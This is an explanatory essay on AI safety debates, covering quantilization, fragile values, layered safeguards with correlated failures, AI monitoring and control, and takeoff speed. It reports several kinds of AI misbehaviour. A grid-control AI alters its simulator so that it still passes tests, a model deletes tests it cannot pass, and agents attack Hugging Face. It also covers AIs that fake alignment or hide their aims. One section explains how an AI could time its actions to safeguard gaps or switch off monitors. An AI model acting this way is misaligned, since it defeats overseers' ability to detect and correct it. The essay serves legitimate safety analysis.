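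### Choosing at random from the best

If the danger comes from optimising too hard, one could build an AI that optimises less. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a precise way to do this, called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, uses the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't penalise causing a crash. An ordinary optimiser picks the plan with the highest expected profit, even if it works by crashing the market. A quantilizer starts from the plans that, say, a human trader might come up with, ranks them by expected profit, and picks one at random from the top 1%.

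Taylor's method comes with a guarantee that is easy to derive. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the trader would choose plan *a*, and let *c*(*a*) be the plan's hidden cost, which is never negative. A quantilizer that uses the top fraction *q* chooses each plan in that fraction with probability *p*(*a*)/*q*, and never chooses any other. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was for the trader. Multiplying each probability by the plan's cost and adding up gives

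expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour.

If one in a million of the trader's plans would crash the market and *q* is 1%, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash on each try. This is true even if all the disastrous plans are in the top 1%, and nobody has to know which plans they are.

*When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no other method gives a better guarantee against hidden harms of this kind. For example, an AI that maximises its score minus a penalty for unusual behaviour can still settle on a single plan, with no limit on the damage if that plan is disastrous.

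The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of ordinary behaviour. A plan that is safe when one trader carries it out may also not be safe when a million AIs do. And the guarantee covers only one decision at a time, so the risk accumulates over thousands of decisions.

The bound also fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Ordinary plans might do unseen harm and unseen good that roughly cancel out, and the quantilizer could then keep the harmful plans and discard the good ones. If both effects can be arbitrarily large, the only safe choice is to set *q* to 100%, which means imitating the trader.

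Finally, a quantilizer can't do much that people wouldn't do. To find a plan that a human trader would find once in a million tries, it needs a *q* of about one in a million, which raises the bound on the chance of a crash to 100%. A quantilizer can therefore be fairly safe with a flawed goal, but it gives up most of what people hope to get from superintelligence.

### Is human value fragile?

Yudkowsky has argued since 2009 that human value is fragile. He thinks that if a powerful AI's values lacked even one important part of ours, the future it built would contain almost nothing of worth. In his best-known example, an AI that shared every human value except our aversion to boredom might work out the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

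Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objected in 2022 that this shows only what happens when somebody removes a whole component. A human face without a nose also looks terribly wrong, but image generators that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. Grace expects AIs that learn values from a great deal of data to make similarly small errors, and she doubts that these would be catastrophic. In the example of the town's water, she expects something like a 60–40 split rather than the 100–0 split that worries Yudkowsky.

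A weakness of Grace's analogy is that an image generator produces typical faces. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for pictures that an image classifier would label with the greatest confidence, and found ones that people couldn't recognise as anything. A model can represent ordinary examples accurately and still be wrong about the most extreme ones. Her argument is therefore strong for AIs that do the kinds of things their training covered, but much weaker for an AI that searches all possible outcomes for the one it rates highest.

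In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy formalize fragility with a theorem about how much information a safe goal must contain. They consider a very capable agent whose fixed goal depends only on outcomes. The goal must contain enough information about human preferences to identify a safe outcome. But the agent may be unable to bring about a particular outcome, so the goal must also identify alternatives. The number of bits required is at least the number needed per safe outcome multiplied by the number of alternatives.

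Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI that runs the software for an electricity grid and whose goal is to reduce outages while passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts something down, so the AI loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The designers could easily forbid either trick once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks to list in advance. They suggest that specifying a safe goal for such an agent might take millions or billions of terabytes.

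That figure depends almost entirely on how rare safe outcomes are. In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the agent can bring about any given outcome with a probability of one in a million, and the designers want a safe result at least half the time. The formula then gives a minimum of about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues get their much larger figure by assuming that it takes terabytes to specify a single outcome. They also assume that the agent can't use what it learns about one kind of outcome to judge other kinds. A person who learns that blackouts are bad, by contrast, can guess that gas leaks are too.

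The same paper proves that limited capability can make a flawed goal useful. However little information a goal carries, some goal of that size, optimised to the right degree, leaves people better off than an untrained agent would. The theorems apply only to a goal that people set once, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI could do better if it kept learning what people want as it worked.

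### What the AI will actually face

Carlsmith accepts much of the fragility argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He agrees that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term values would lead to a world with almost no value, and he thinks current training methods probably can't get such values exactly right. But he argues that developers don't need to get them exactly right, because they should be building AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power, rather than an AI that people could trust to run the universe.

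On this view, an AI needs to behave well in the situations it will face, including any in which it could do serious damage. It doesn't need goals that would still look good after unlimited optimisation. Carlsmith compares this to image recognition. Researchers can construct pictures that fool a classifier but not a person, yet the classifier may still be reliable enough for everyday use.

The AI's motives would also have to differ from the goals in Marklund and colleagues' theorem, which depend only on outcomes. Carlsmith has in mind motives that apply directly to actions, such as a refusal to lie. An agent with that motive won't lie now, even to prevent itself from telling five lies later. It isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, so it has no reason to take over the world to reduce that number further.

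Carlsmith concedes that this doesn't remove the need for long-term goals. Companies will want AIs that can, for instance, make money over several years without breaking the law, even when the law gets in the way. An AI that pursues profit hard enough may find a plan that technically obeys its restrictions but is still disastrous. He replies that the AI's reluctance to do wrong and its fear of failing can outweigh its ambition if taking over is difficult. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI, so even a slight benefit would tempt it. That may be true of a superintelligence, but Carlsmith is mainly concerned with the less powerful AIs that could help people make later ones safe.

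The incidents of 2026 partly support him. He wrote that when AIs misbehaved, they mostly did so for reasons people could understand, such as finishing a task, and this fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But any reluctance to do wrong that those agents had learned in training was too weak to stop most of them.

A further difficulty is that the choices an AI will actually face depend partly on the AI. One that looks for unusual options will find situations its developers never thought to test. The more it searches, the closer the standard of behaving well in practice comes to the much harder standard of behaving well under unlimited optimisation. Carlsmith's distinction is therefore most reassuring for AIs with limited abilities and options. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to refuse power.

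### Would an AI that cared slightly about people spare them?

Carlsmith accepts that value is fragile, except in the case of an AI that gives some real weight to exactly the right thing. A superintelligence might have so many resources that even a very small weight would be enough. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has similarly argued that an AI might well leave people alive, since it may care about them a little and sparing them would take very little of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this.

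The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Suppose an AI could capture all the Sun's light, and it gave people a weight of one in two billion and its own projects the rest. If it has diminishing returns, so that each doubling of resources is worth the same to it, it will divide the light in proportion to the weights, and the Earth will keep its sunlight. But if each extra unit of light is worth as much to it as the last, it will give everything to the use with the greater weight, and people would get nothing even if their weight were 49%.

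How much the AI cares about humans may matter less than whether its other desires can ever be satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that at least one of an AI's many desires will be impossible to satisfy, so it will always have a use for the last bit of sunlight. Christiano's side can answer that people also have endless desires and still set aside nature reserves. But people also cut down rainforests without wishing the animals any harm, a common comparison that Marklund and colleagues make.

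Yudkowsky and Soares also object that an AI that cares slightly about people might care about something slightly different from what people want. It might prefer people who are easier to please, or be content to keep a few in storage. Similarly, humans are fond of dogs but have bred some with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe.

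## Whether several leaky safeguards add up to a strong one

Defence in depth is standard in dangerous industries. It means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. A nuclear power station, for instance, needs reliable equipment for normal running, instruments that detect trouble, and an emergency plan in case both fail.

In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason compares each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident normally happens only when the holes in many slices line up. For example, if a hospital doctor prescribes ten times the right dose, the patient is harmed only if the pharmacist and the nurse both miss the error.

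Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are slips and rule-breaking by the people doing the work, and they usually don't last long. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and can go unnoticed for years. If the hospital is badly understaffed, the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse may all be exhausted on the same night, and the three checks then fail together. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Reason thinks people can find and fix latent conditions before an accident, whereas it is often hard to foresee exactly what form an active failure will take.

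### The cost of a shared cause

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of an AI with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, whatever defeats one safeguard defeats them all, and the probability stays at 10%.

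Most real safeguards are somewhere in between. Reliability engineers have a simple way to represent this, the beta-factor model. It assigns a fraction *β* of each safeguard's failures to a cause that defeats every safeguard at once, and treats the remaining failures as independent. If each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *p*, then

chance that all fail ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p* is 10% and *β* is 5%. The first term is then 0.5%, however many safeguards there are.

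| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail if failures are independent | Chance that all fail if 5% of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.50% |

The second and third safeguards help a lot, but the next seven together lower the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A developer with three safeguards would do much better to reduce the shared fraction from 5% to 1%, which would lower the risk to about 0.2%. A developer who had ten safeguards and wrongly assumed they were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of fifty million.

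The model is pessimistic in one way, because a shared cause seldom defeats every safeguard. A power cut may disable an electronic lock and a burglar alarm, but it won't affect a guard dog. Independence therefore matters more than the number of layers. With three safeguards in place, a fourth of the same kind would lower the risk only from 0.59% to 0.51%, while one that failed just as often, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to 0.06%.

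### How often AI systems fail together

The 5% figure is only an illustration. The closest real measurements come from software engineering, where people have long hoped to make programs more reliable by writing several versions and taking a vote among their outputs.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea with 27 programmers at two universities. Each programmer independently wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million random test cases, the programs failed on the same cases far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of programmers. They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the initial screening. Two or more of these failed on 429 of the million cases, compared with about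 115 expected from independent failures. Many of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification that every agent had to work from. In Reason's terms, the specification was a latent condition.

Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 of the million cases, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 131, about a third as many. More than two-thirds of the possible groups made no errors. If the programs had failed independently, however, the average group would have failed on less than one case, making it hundreds of times as reliable as the average program.

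Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found something similar with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

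These results matter for AI safety because companies increasingly use AI to check AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a company in which one AI writes software, a second defends it and a third tries to break it. If all three are versions of one model, the third will tend to overlook the flaws that the first introduced without noticing.

Buying the models from different companies is only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random errors. When one model marked another's answers, it gave credit for mistakes it would have made itself. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation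 of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three forecasters whose typical errors are equally large reduces the typical error by about 32% at a correlation of 0.2, but by only 8% at 0.77.

Kim and colleagues and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also both found that more accurate models had more similar errors. AI checks may still become safer as models improve, because better models make fewer mistakes. In the beta-factor model, if each safeguard's failure rate fell from 10% to 2% while the shared fraction rose from 5% to 20%, the minimum risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.4%. That is a small improvement, even though each safeguard would fail only a fifth as often. All of these studies measured honest mistakes on tests, so they don't estimate how often, say, a monitor misses the same misbehaviour that training failed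 to remove.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai approach the question from the other direction, by asking which conditions could defeat several alignment techniques at once. They consider seven techniques:

- **RLHF** trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
- **AI feedback** replaces some or all of those judgements with an AI's, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will learn what the supervisor meant without copying its mistakes.
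- **Debate** has two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person divide a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a new AI to do the whole task.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that would explain and predict things but have no goals of its own.

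The table lists the seven conditions, which Dung and Mai call failure modes, starting with the one that threatens the most techniques.

| Failure mode | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |
| AI capability becomes extreme or grows in sudden jumps | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI |
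| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, amplification |
| AIs collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, amplification; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
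| Developers can't or won't pay the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that safety requires | Amplification, Scientist AI; unclear for debate |

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models. But they share five of the seven failure modes, so using all three gives much less protection than three independent safeguards would. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone would be very risky.

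Scientist AI and amplification avoid most of these shared weaknesses, but private companies probably won't pay for them while they fear falling behind. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might. They also see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the only failure mode that clearly threatens both is good behaviour not carrying over to new situations. But when they wrote, they knew of nobody who had built debate into a highly capable general AI.

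They also advise researchers to favour techniques that fail in different conditions, often even over more reliable ones. Suppose an AI already has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance.

The failure mode about capability combines two problems, AI that is too capable and jumps in capability that are too large. RLHF and debate stop working once people can no longer judge what the AI produces, and a capable enough Scientist AI might be dangerous because even a chatbot without goals could manipulate people. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation can fail when one generation of AI is too weak to supervise the next, so a single large jump could defeat both. Smaller steps between generations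 would make these two techniques safer, but would only postpone failures in the other three.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it can't be used to calculate *β*, because two techniques may both be vulnerable to collusion, for example, without failing on the same occasion. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, although a monitor could fail for quite different reasons from the training it backs up.

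### Why developers rely on layers

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), includes two lines of defence against a misaligned AI. Developers first try to train the model to be aligned. In case this fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does, much as a bank guards against theft by its own employees.

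Some of the plans help keep the layers independent. The people who attack the safeguards in tests should be separate from those who build them, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. Shah and colleagues also warn against using a monitor's verdicts to train the model, because the model might learn to hide its bad behaviour from the monitor. Any bad behaviour that survived training would then be the kind the monitor misses, so the monitor would add very little protection as a second layer.

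Shah and colleagues plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the new risks of superintelligence for later, and don't claim that their safeguards will contain an AI of unlimited ability. They also assume that capability won't make large jumps when computing power and research effort grow gradually, so developers can test and correct their safeguards as they go. They accept that progress could still be very fast in calendar time.

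Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, doubts that anyone will find a single brilliant idea that makes AI safe. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he expects the work to resemble computer security, where a discovery helps only if there is a system that can apply it. Finding a flaw in an operating system, for example, protects users only if their computers can receive a trustworthy update. Barak therefore wants developers to build the layers of safeguards now. He points out that experts knew of weaknesses in the security algorithm MD5 by 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

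Barak considers detection more important than refusal. An attacker who wants dangerous information has to get past the refusals only once, but has to escape detection on every attempt. A monitor can also flag requests that are probably innocent, because an investigation inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal does. Detection works well if the monitor's misses are mostly random. But a monitor that fails to recognise a certain kind of request will probably keep missing it on repeated attempts.

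Commercial aviation shows what layered safeguards can achieve. Barak puts the rate of fatal accidents at about one in 16 million flights. But reducing deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of about a hundred took fifty years, and he doesn't think AI developers have that long. They also lack a measure of success as simple as whether a plane landed safely.

Barak treats other AIs as a further safeguard. He argues that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence, because the damage it could do would depend on its power relative to everyone else's. Two hundred years ago, a country with North Korea's present weapons might have ruled the world, but today North Korea is a poor and isolated state. In the same way, aligned AIs with far more computing power could hold a misaligned one in check. This would greatly reduce the need for every AI to be safe, but only if the other AIs don't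 share the misaligned one's flaw. If a few companies train all the most powerful AIs by similar methods, whatever misaligns one could misalign many others.

### An AI that lines up the holes

In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes in the safeguards move at random. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a study of how health professionals understand the model, notes that it emphasizes randomness rather than deliberate action. A capable AI trying to escape its safeguards could wait for the holes to line up or cause them to line up.

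Suppose three independent safeguards each fail on 10% of days. All three fail on one day in a thousand, so an accident that strikes on a random day has a 0.1% chance of getting past them. An AI that could see which safeguards were working would wait for a day when all three failed, which would take less than three years on average. If it could switch one of them off, the average wait would fall to about a hundred days.

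Even someone who intends no harm can defeat several layers in this way. Reason recounts that the operators at Chernobyl broke the plant's rules and switched off one safety system after another. An AI agent that maintains a company's computers could similarly switch off the monitors that run on them, perhaps just to finish a job.

Developers can make this harder by keeping the AI from knowing whether a monitor is working, so it can't tell when to act, and by denying it access to the monitor, so it can't switch the monitor off. Quick repairs shorten the time in which holes can line up. But developers can overestimate how well they have separated things, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

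Getting past different layers can also take different abilities. An AI might be good enough at persuasion to fool a human reviewer but not good enough at hacking to disable an alarm. The "belt and braces" claim that Armstrong describes assumes that such AIs are rare. But today's models are much better at some tasks than at others, so there is probably a range of ability in which an AI can get past some layers but not all of them. Within that range, the layers it fails to beat can reveal that it tried. Extra layers may add very little against an AI above that range. The objection is therefore strong against relying on layers to contain a superintelligence, but much weaker against a plan like Google DeepMind's, which doesn't cover superintelligence.

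### A climb to Armageddon

Some philosophers argue that leaky safeguards could be worse than none. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't save her, so anyone who gives it to her only makes her fall from higher up. Their argument about AI has four premises:

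1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. With safeguards, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people shouldn't provide safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues find this conclusion surprising and somewhat disturbing, but they think the argument stands up well to objections.

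Cappelen and colleagues defend the claim that failure is certain by pointing out that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. They add that safety requires precision, which is increasingly hard to improve, while destruction requires none. A fixed yearly risk, however small, makes failure almost certain eventually. But if the risk were 1% this year and halved every year after that, the total risk over all time would be only about 2%. They would reply that human fallibility keeps the risk from falling below some limit. If that limit were one in 10,000 a year, failure would eventually come, but it would take 10,000 years on average, and few people would refuse a safeguard today for that reason.

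The second premise has exceptions that Cappelen and colleagues partly accept. If an AI's failure would already kill everyone, making the AI more powerful can hardly make the failure worse, although they suggest that an AI might do worse things than kill. They also concede that the climber may be better off with handles fixed to the rock, because although she will climb higher, she can grab a handle as she falls. A monitor that can interrupt an AI is more like a handle than like chalk, since it can prevent some failures and cut others short. They answer that limiting damage is even harder than preventing it, just as ripples in a pond are easy to make and very hard to undo. That is a good reason not to rely on cleaning up afterwards, but it is a weaker objection to a monitor that stops an AI partway through a failure.

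The argument's biggest weakness is that its third premise counts only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be a larger one. They agree, but argue that with AI, a small disaster might prevent a larger one by prompting people to take more safety measures. This reply assumes that safety measures do some good, at least after a disaster.

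The question, then, is whether an early disaster would reduce the later danger by more than safeguards would. Cappelen and colleagues have a point, because in a world of eight billion people, a disaster that killed 10,000 would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 800,000. But by the same arithmetic, safeguards would be worth having if they lowered that chance by more than the disaster would.

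With several layers, developers can also discover a failure before it kills anyone. When a monitor stops something that training should have prevented, they learn that the training failed. Reason calls such near misses "free lessons", and thinks the Soviet Union's failure to report them contributed crucially to the Chernobyl disaster. The AI break-ins of 2026 killed nobody, but they led Anthropic to test new training and better monitors.

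The argument is more convincing for safeguards that help developers build stronger AI but stop working once it is strong enough. RLHF, as Dung and Mai note, also makes models more useful, so it helps companies sell them and pay for stronger ones, and it stops working when people can no longer judge the results. Cappelen and colleagues warn that an AI that seems safe will attract more money and bring dangerous systems sooner. A developer could avoid this by building nothing stronger until it understood why a layer had failed. A developer that fixed the layer without understanding the failure and went on to build stronger systems would make their third premise true.

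## One chance or many: how far the argument depends on a fast takeoff

People can learn from a failed safeguard only if they survive the failure and have time to apply the lesson. Many who demand near-perfect safety expect a fast takeoff to rule out both. Their critics reply that AI has been improving gradually. But people use "fast takeoff" for four different claims:

1. AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or months.
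2. At some step there is a discontinuity, so that one system is far more capable than the last and nobody gets to study anything in between.
3. One AI gets so far ahead that no country, company or other AI can hold it in check.
4. There is a point of no return, after which people can no longer correct or stop a misaligned AI.

A fast takeoff, a huge jump in capability, a single AI in the lead and a point of no return can each happen without the others. A long takeoff would contain a huge jump if progress stalled for years and somebody then found a much better method, because the data centres to run it would already exist. A three-month takeoff could consist of many small steps, and several AIs could improve rapidly together. People could also reach a point of no return slowly, by handing over one decision after another until they couldn't take them back.

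The case for near-perfect safety depends on there being a point of no return, because people may still be able to repair a mistake made before it. In 2025 there was a long argument about whether the case depends on anything else.

### Collier and Harms

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier quoted the sentence "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." She thought the book's pessimism about that one shot relied on the unstated assumption that today's AIs are too unlike a superintelligence to teach us anything about it. She wrote that if progress is continuous, even "relatively fast and continuous", people will have more than one shot.

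Her objection was therefore mainly to the discontinuity. She pointed out that AI has followed fairly predictable trends, and that it has spent plenty of time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, though Yudkowsky once expected it to spend almost none there.

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that people can have only one shot even at a problem they understand quite well. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid heading for Earth, with time for a single attempt to deflect it. Engineers' knowledge of spacecraft is all relevant, but they still get one shot, because a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible. Harms agreed that slow progress would help and that work on weaker AIs would probably make people better at alignment, but he didn't count that practice as extra shots. If a weak AI tries to take over and fails, its makers learn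 something, but they still have no experience of an AI strong enough to succeed.

Collier replied in the comments that she had overstated the book's view of an intelligence explosion. She still thought its argument depended on "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first artificial general intelligence and earlier systems. Without one, in her view, the book might show that disaster is possible, but not the certainty stated in its title. She would have agreed with a book that argued that the chance of disaster was unacceptably high.

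She also questioned whether every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, since that depends on the world as well as on the AI. Stories of AI takeover often involve feats of biological engineering, and the biologists she had asked thought these would require many slow experiments, however clever the AI was. If so, AIs might be better than human experts for a long time without being able to defeat humanity, and the outcome would depend a lot on what people did during that time.

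Harms conceded that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. That left open how much practice on weak AIs improves the odds with a strong one, and the asteroid comparison doesn't settle this. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its orbit. The rehearsal made it more likely that we could deflect a dangerous asteroid, even though we would still have only one chance. It was useful because an asteroid responds to a collision the same way whether or not it is heading for Earth, but an AI might behave differently once it becomes dangerous.

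### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares think the change is in the AI's own options. "Before", in their terms, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals. "After", it would succeed if it tried. Their book's online supplement, in a passage quoted under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the difference with a colleague called Bob. Suppose you test whether Bob could be trusted as dictator of your country by making him pretend dictator of your town. Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

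The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes no confident view on whether AI will pause at some level on its way to superintelligence. Its best guess is that intelligence has thresholds, but it calls this "ultimately just a guess" and says its argument doesn't hinge on it.

Yudkowsky made the same point with a dragon analogy in the discussion of MIRI's essay *The Problem*. Suppose a city raises a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. Its keepers can practise only while it is small, and what they learn then has to work the first time on the adult. This holds whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, and even if there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

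Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepted that the two situations differ but denied that this makes failure likely. A machine built in America, he said, usually works in Australia. There are exceptions. An American hairdryer may burn out in Australia because the mains voltage is about twice as high, though an American wristwatch will work fine. To predict which machines will fail, we need to know what changes between the two countries and which machines depend on it. Shlegeris asked Yudkowsky for this kind of detail about AI.

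Yudkowsky replied that many things change at once. If there were two dozen changes, careful researchers might notice early signs of twelve and foresee another six, which would leave six that nobody had thought of. He also doubted that even two-thirds of the solutions developed on weaker AIs would work the first time on one that could kill everyone, and said two-thirds wouldn't be enough.

If all eighteen solutions had to work, and each had an independent two-thirds chance, the chance of success would be about 0.07%. At 99% each, it would be 83%. But if whatever made one solution work also made the others work, a two-thirds chance for each could mean a two-thirds chance overall. We can therefore conclude very little from the number of changes without evidence about how well alignment methods carry over. In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and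 an optimist, the optimist grants that the danger is real but points out that modern AI works only because training carries over to new cases.

A sudden disaster doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, because a gradual change can cause an abrupt failure. A comment on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* cites the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster. Temperature falls smoothly, but a seal either holds back the hot gas or doesn't. Another commenter replied that this example doesn't show that such a disaster is likely.

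### The steam engine without brakes

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, argues that the first dangerous AI could kill everyone even if alignment is no harder than building a steam engine. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot is said to have crashed it into a wall because he had left out the brakes. Earlier steam devices hadn't needed brakes because they were stationary pumps. Dickens asks readers to imagine having to build the first such vehicle when any mistake would kill them.

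The first steam vehicles are an example of how little a slow takeoff might help. Engineers had worked with steam for seventy years without learning how to stop a vehicle, because the problem appeared only when the machine began to move. But they could have learned about it from anyone who had driven a loaded cart downhill and knew that heavy things are hard to stop. A cautious inventor could also have tested the vehicle in an open field. AI developers have similar options if they can give a model new powers a little at a time, but not if its first serious mistake is fatal.

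Dickens thinks we would probably be all right if alignment were easy and existing methods carried over to superintelligence. Even then, he puts the chance that misaligned AI causes extinction at about 10%, partly because a company might skip the necessary work for fear of losing a race.

Christiano takes the most useful middle position. He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky often goes on to wrongly conclude that nothing can be learned from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano's objection doesn't depend on a slow takeoff, since he has also said that AI is likely to go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, and possibly within months, and that this makes alignment harder.

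### Twelve rounds or one

Suppose developers need three months to find an AI's faults, fix them and train a new model. If three years pass between the first AI capable enough to show dangerous faults and the first that could take over, developers can do this 12 times, but if only three months pass, they can do it once.

If there are 20 faults at the start and each round removes half of those that remain, one round leaves ten. Twelve rounds leave an average of 0.005, or about a one-in-200 chance that any fault survives. On these assumptions, a method that misses half the faults every time is good enough if a slow takeoff allows twelve rounds, but far too weak if a fast takeoff allows only one.

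Now suppose that one of the 20 faults appears only in an AI that could take over, so none of the 12 rounds will find it. Extra time removes the other 19 faults but not this one, just as extra safeguards can't remove the risk from a cause of failure they all share. In a slow takeoff, the case for near-perfection therefore depends on whether such faults exist.

If an AI hid its aims until it could win, people would have only one chance to make it safe. Boaz Barak finds this unlikely. In the discussion of *A non-review*, he argues that there will be a long series of models, each slightly more capable and trusted with slightly more responsibility than the last. AI would be like a politician who serves as mayor of a town, then governor of a province, before anyone puts him in charge of the world. On this view, an untrustworthy AI would go unnoticed only if its deception worked every time, even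 while it was still making mistakes at everything else.

If each generation of a scheming AI had a 20% chance of giving itself away, the chance that it stayed hidden would be 80% after one generation but only 7% after twelve. One of Barak's opponents replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI wouldn't act too early, because that would be an obviously bad strategy. If an AI behaves well until it is sure to win, its chance of giving itself away in each generation falls from 20% to nearly zero, and extra generations hardly help to catch it.

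So far the evidence favours Barak. The agents that broke into Hugging Face misbehaved long before they could have taken over anything, and for aims that people could discover. But those agents weren't trying to hide a plan for the distant future, and an AI that successfully hid one would leave no evidence. Barak doesn't claim that a long series of warnings guarantees a good outcome, because he thinks people might explain the warnings away and miss every chance to act on them.

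Yudkowsky thinks developers are already moving on without fixing the problems they find. When Shlegeris described how developers could improve their methods over time, Yudkowsky pointed out that Anthropic's Sonnet model was deleting tests it couldn't pass and asked where the worldwide halt was. His question is fair, since the 12-round calculation depends on developers fixing what they find before they move on. Shlegeris replied that he was discussing what would happen if everything did go gradually, which Yudkowsky had granted for the sake of argument.

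Shlegeris also distinguishes the level of ability at which AIs start plotting against people from the level at which a plot would succeed. If AIs start plotting well before they could succeed, developers can catch clumsy plotters and see which remedies work. If they start well after, people will first have AIs that are more capable than humans but aren't plotting, and these could help with the problem. The situation is worst if the two levels are close together.

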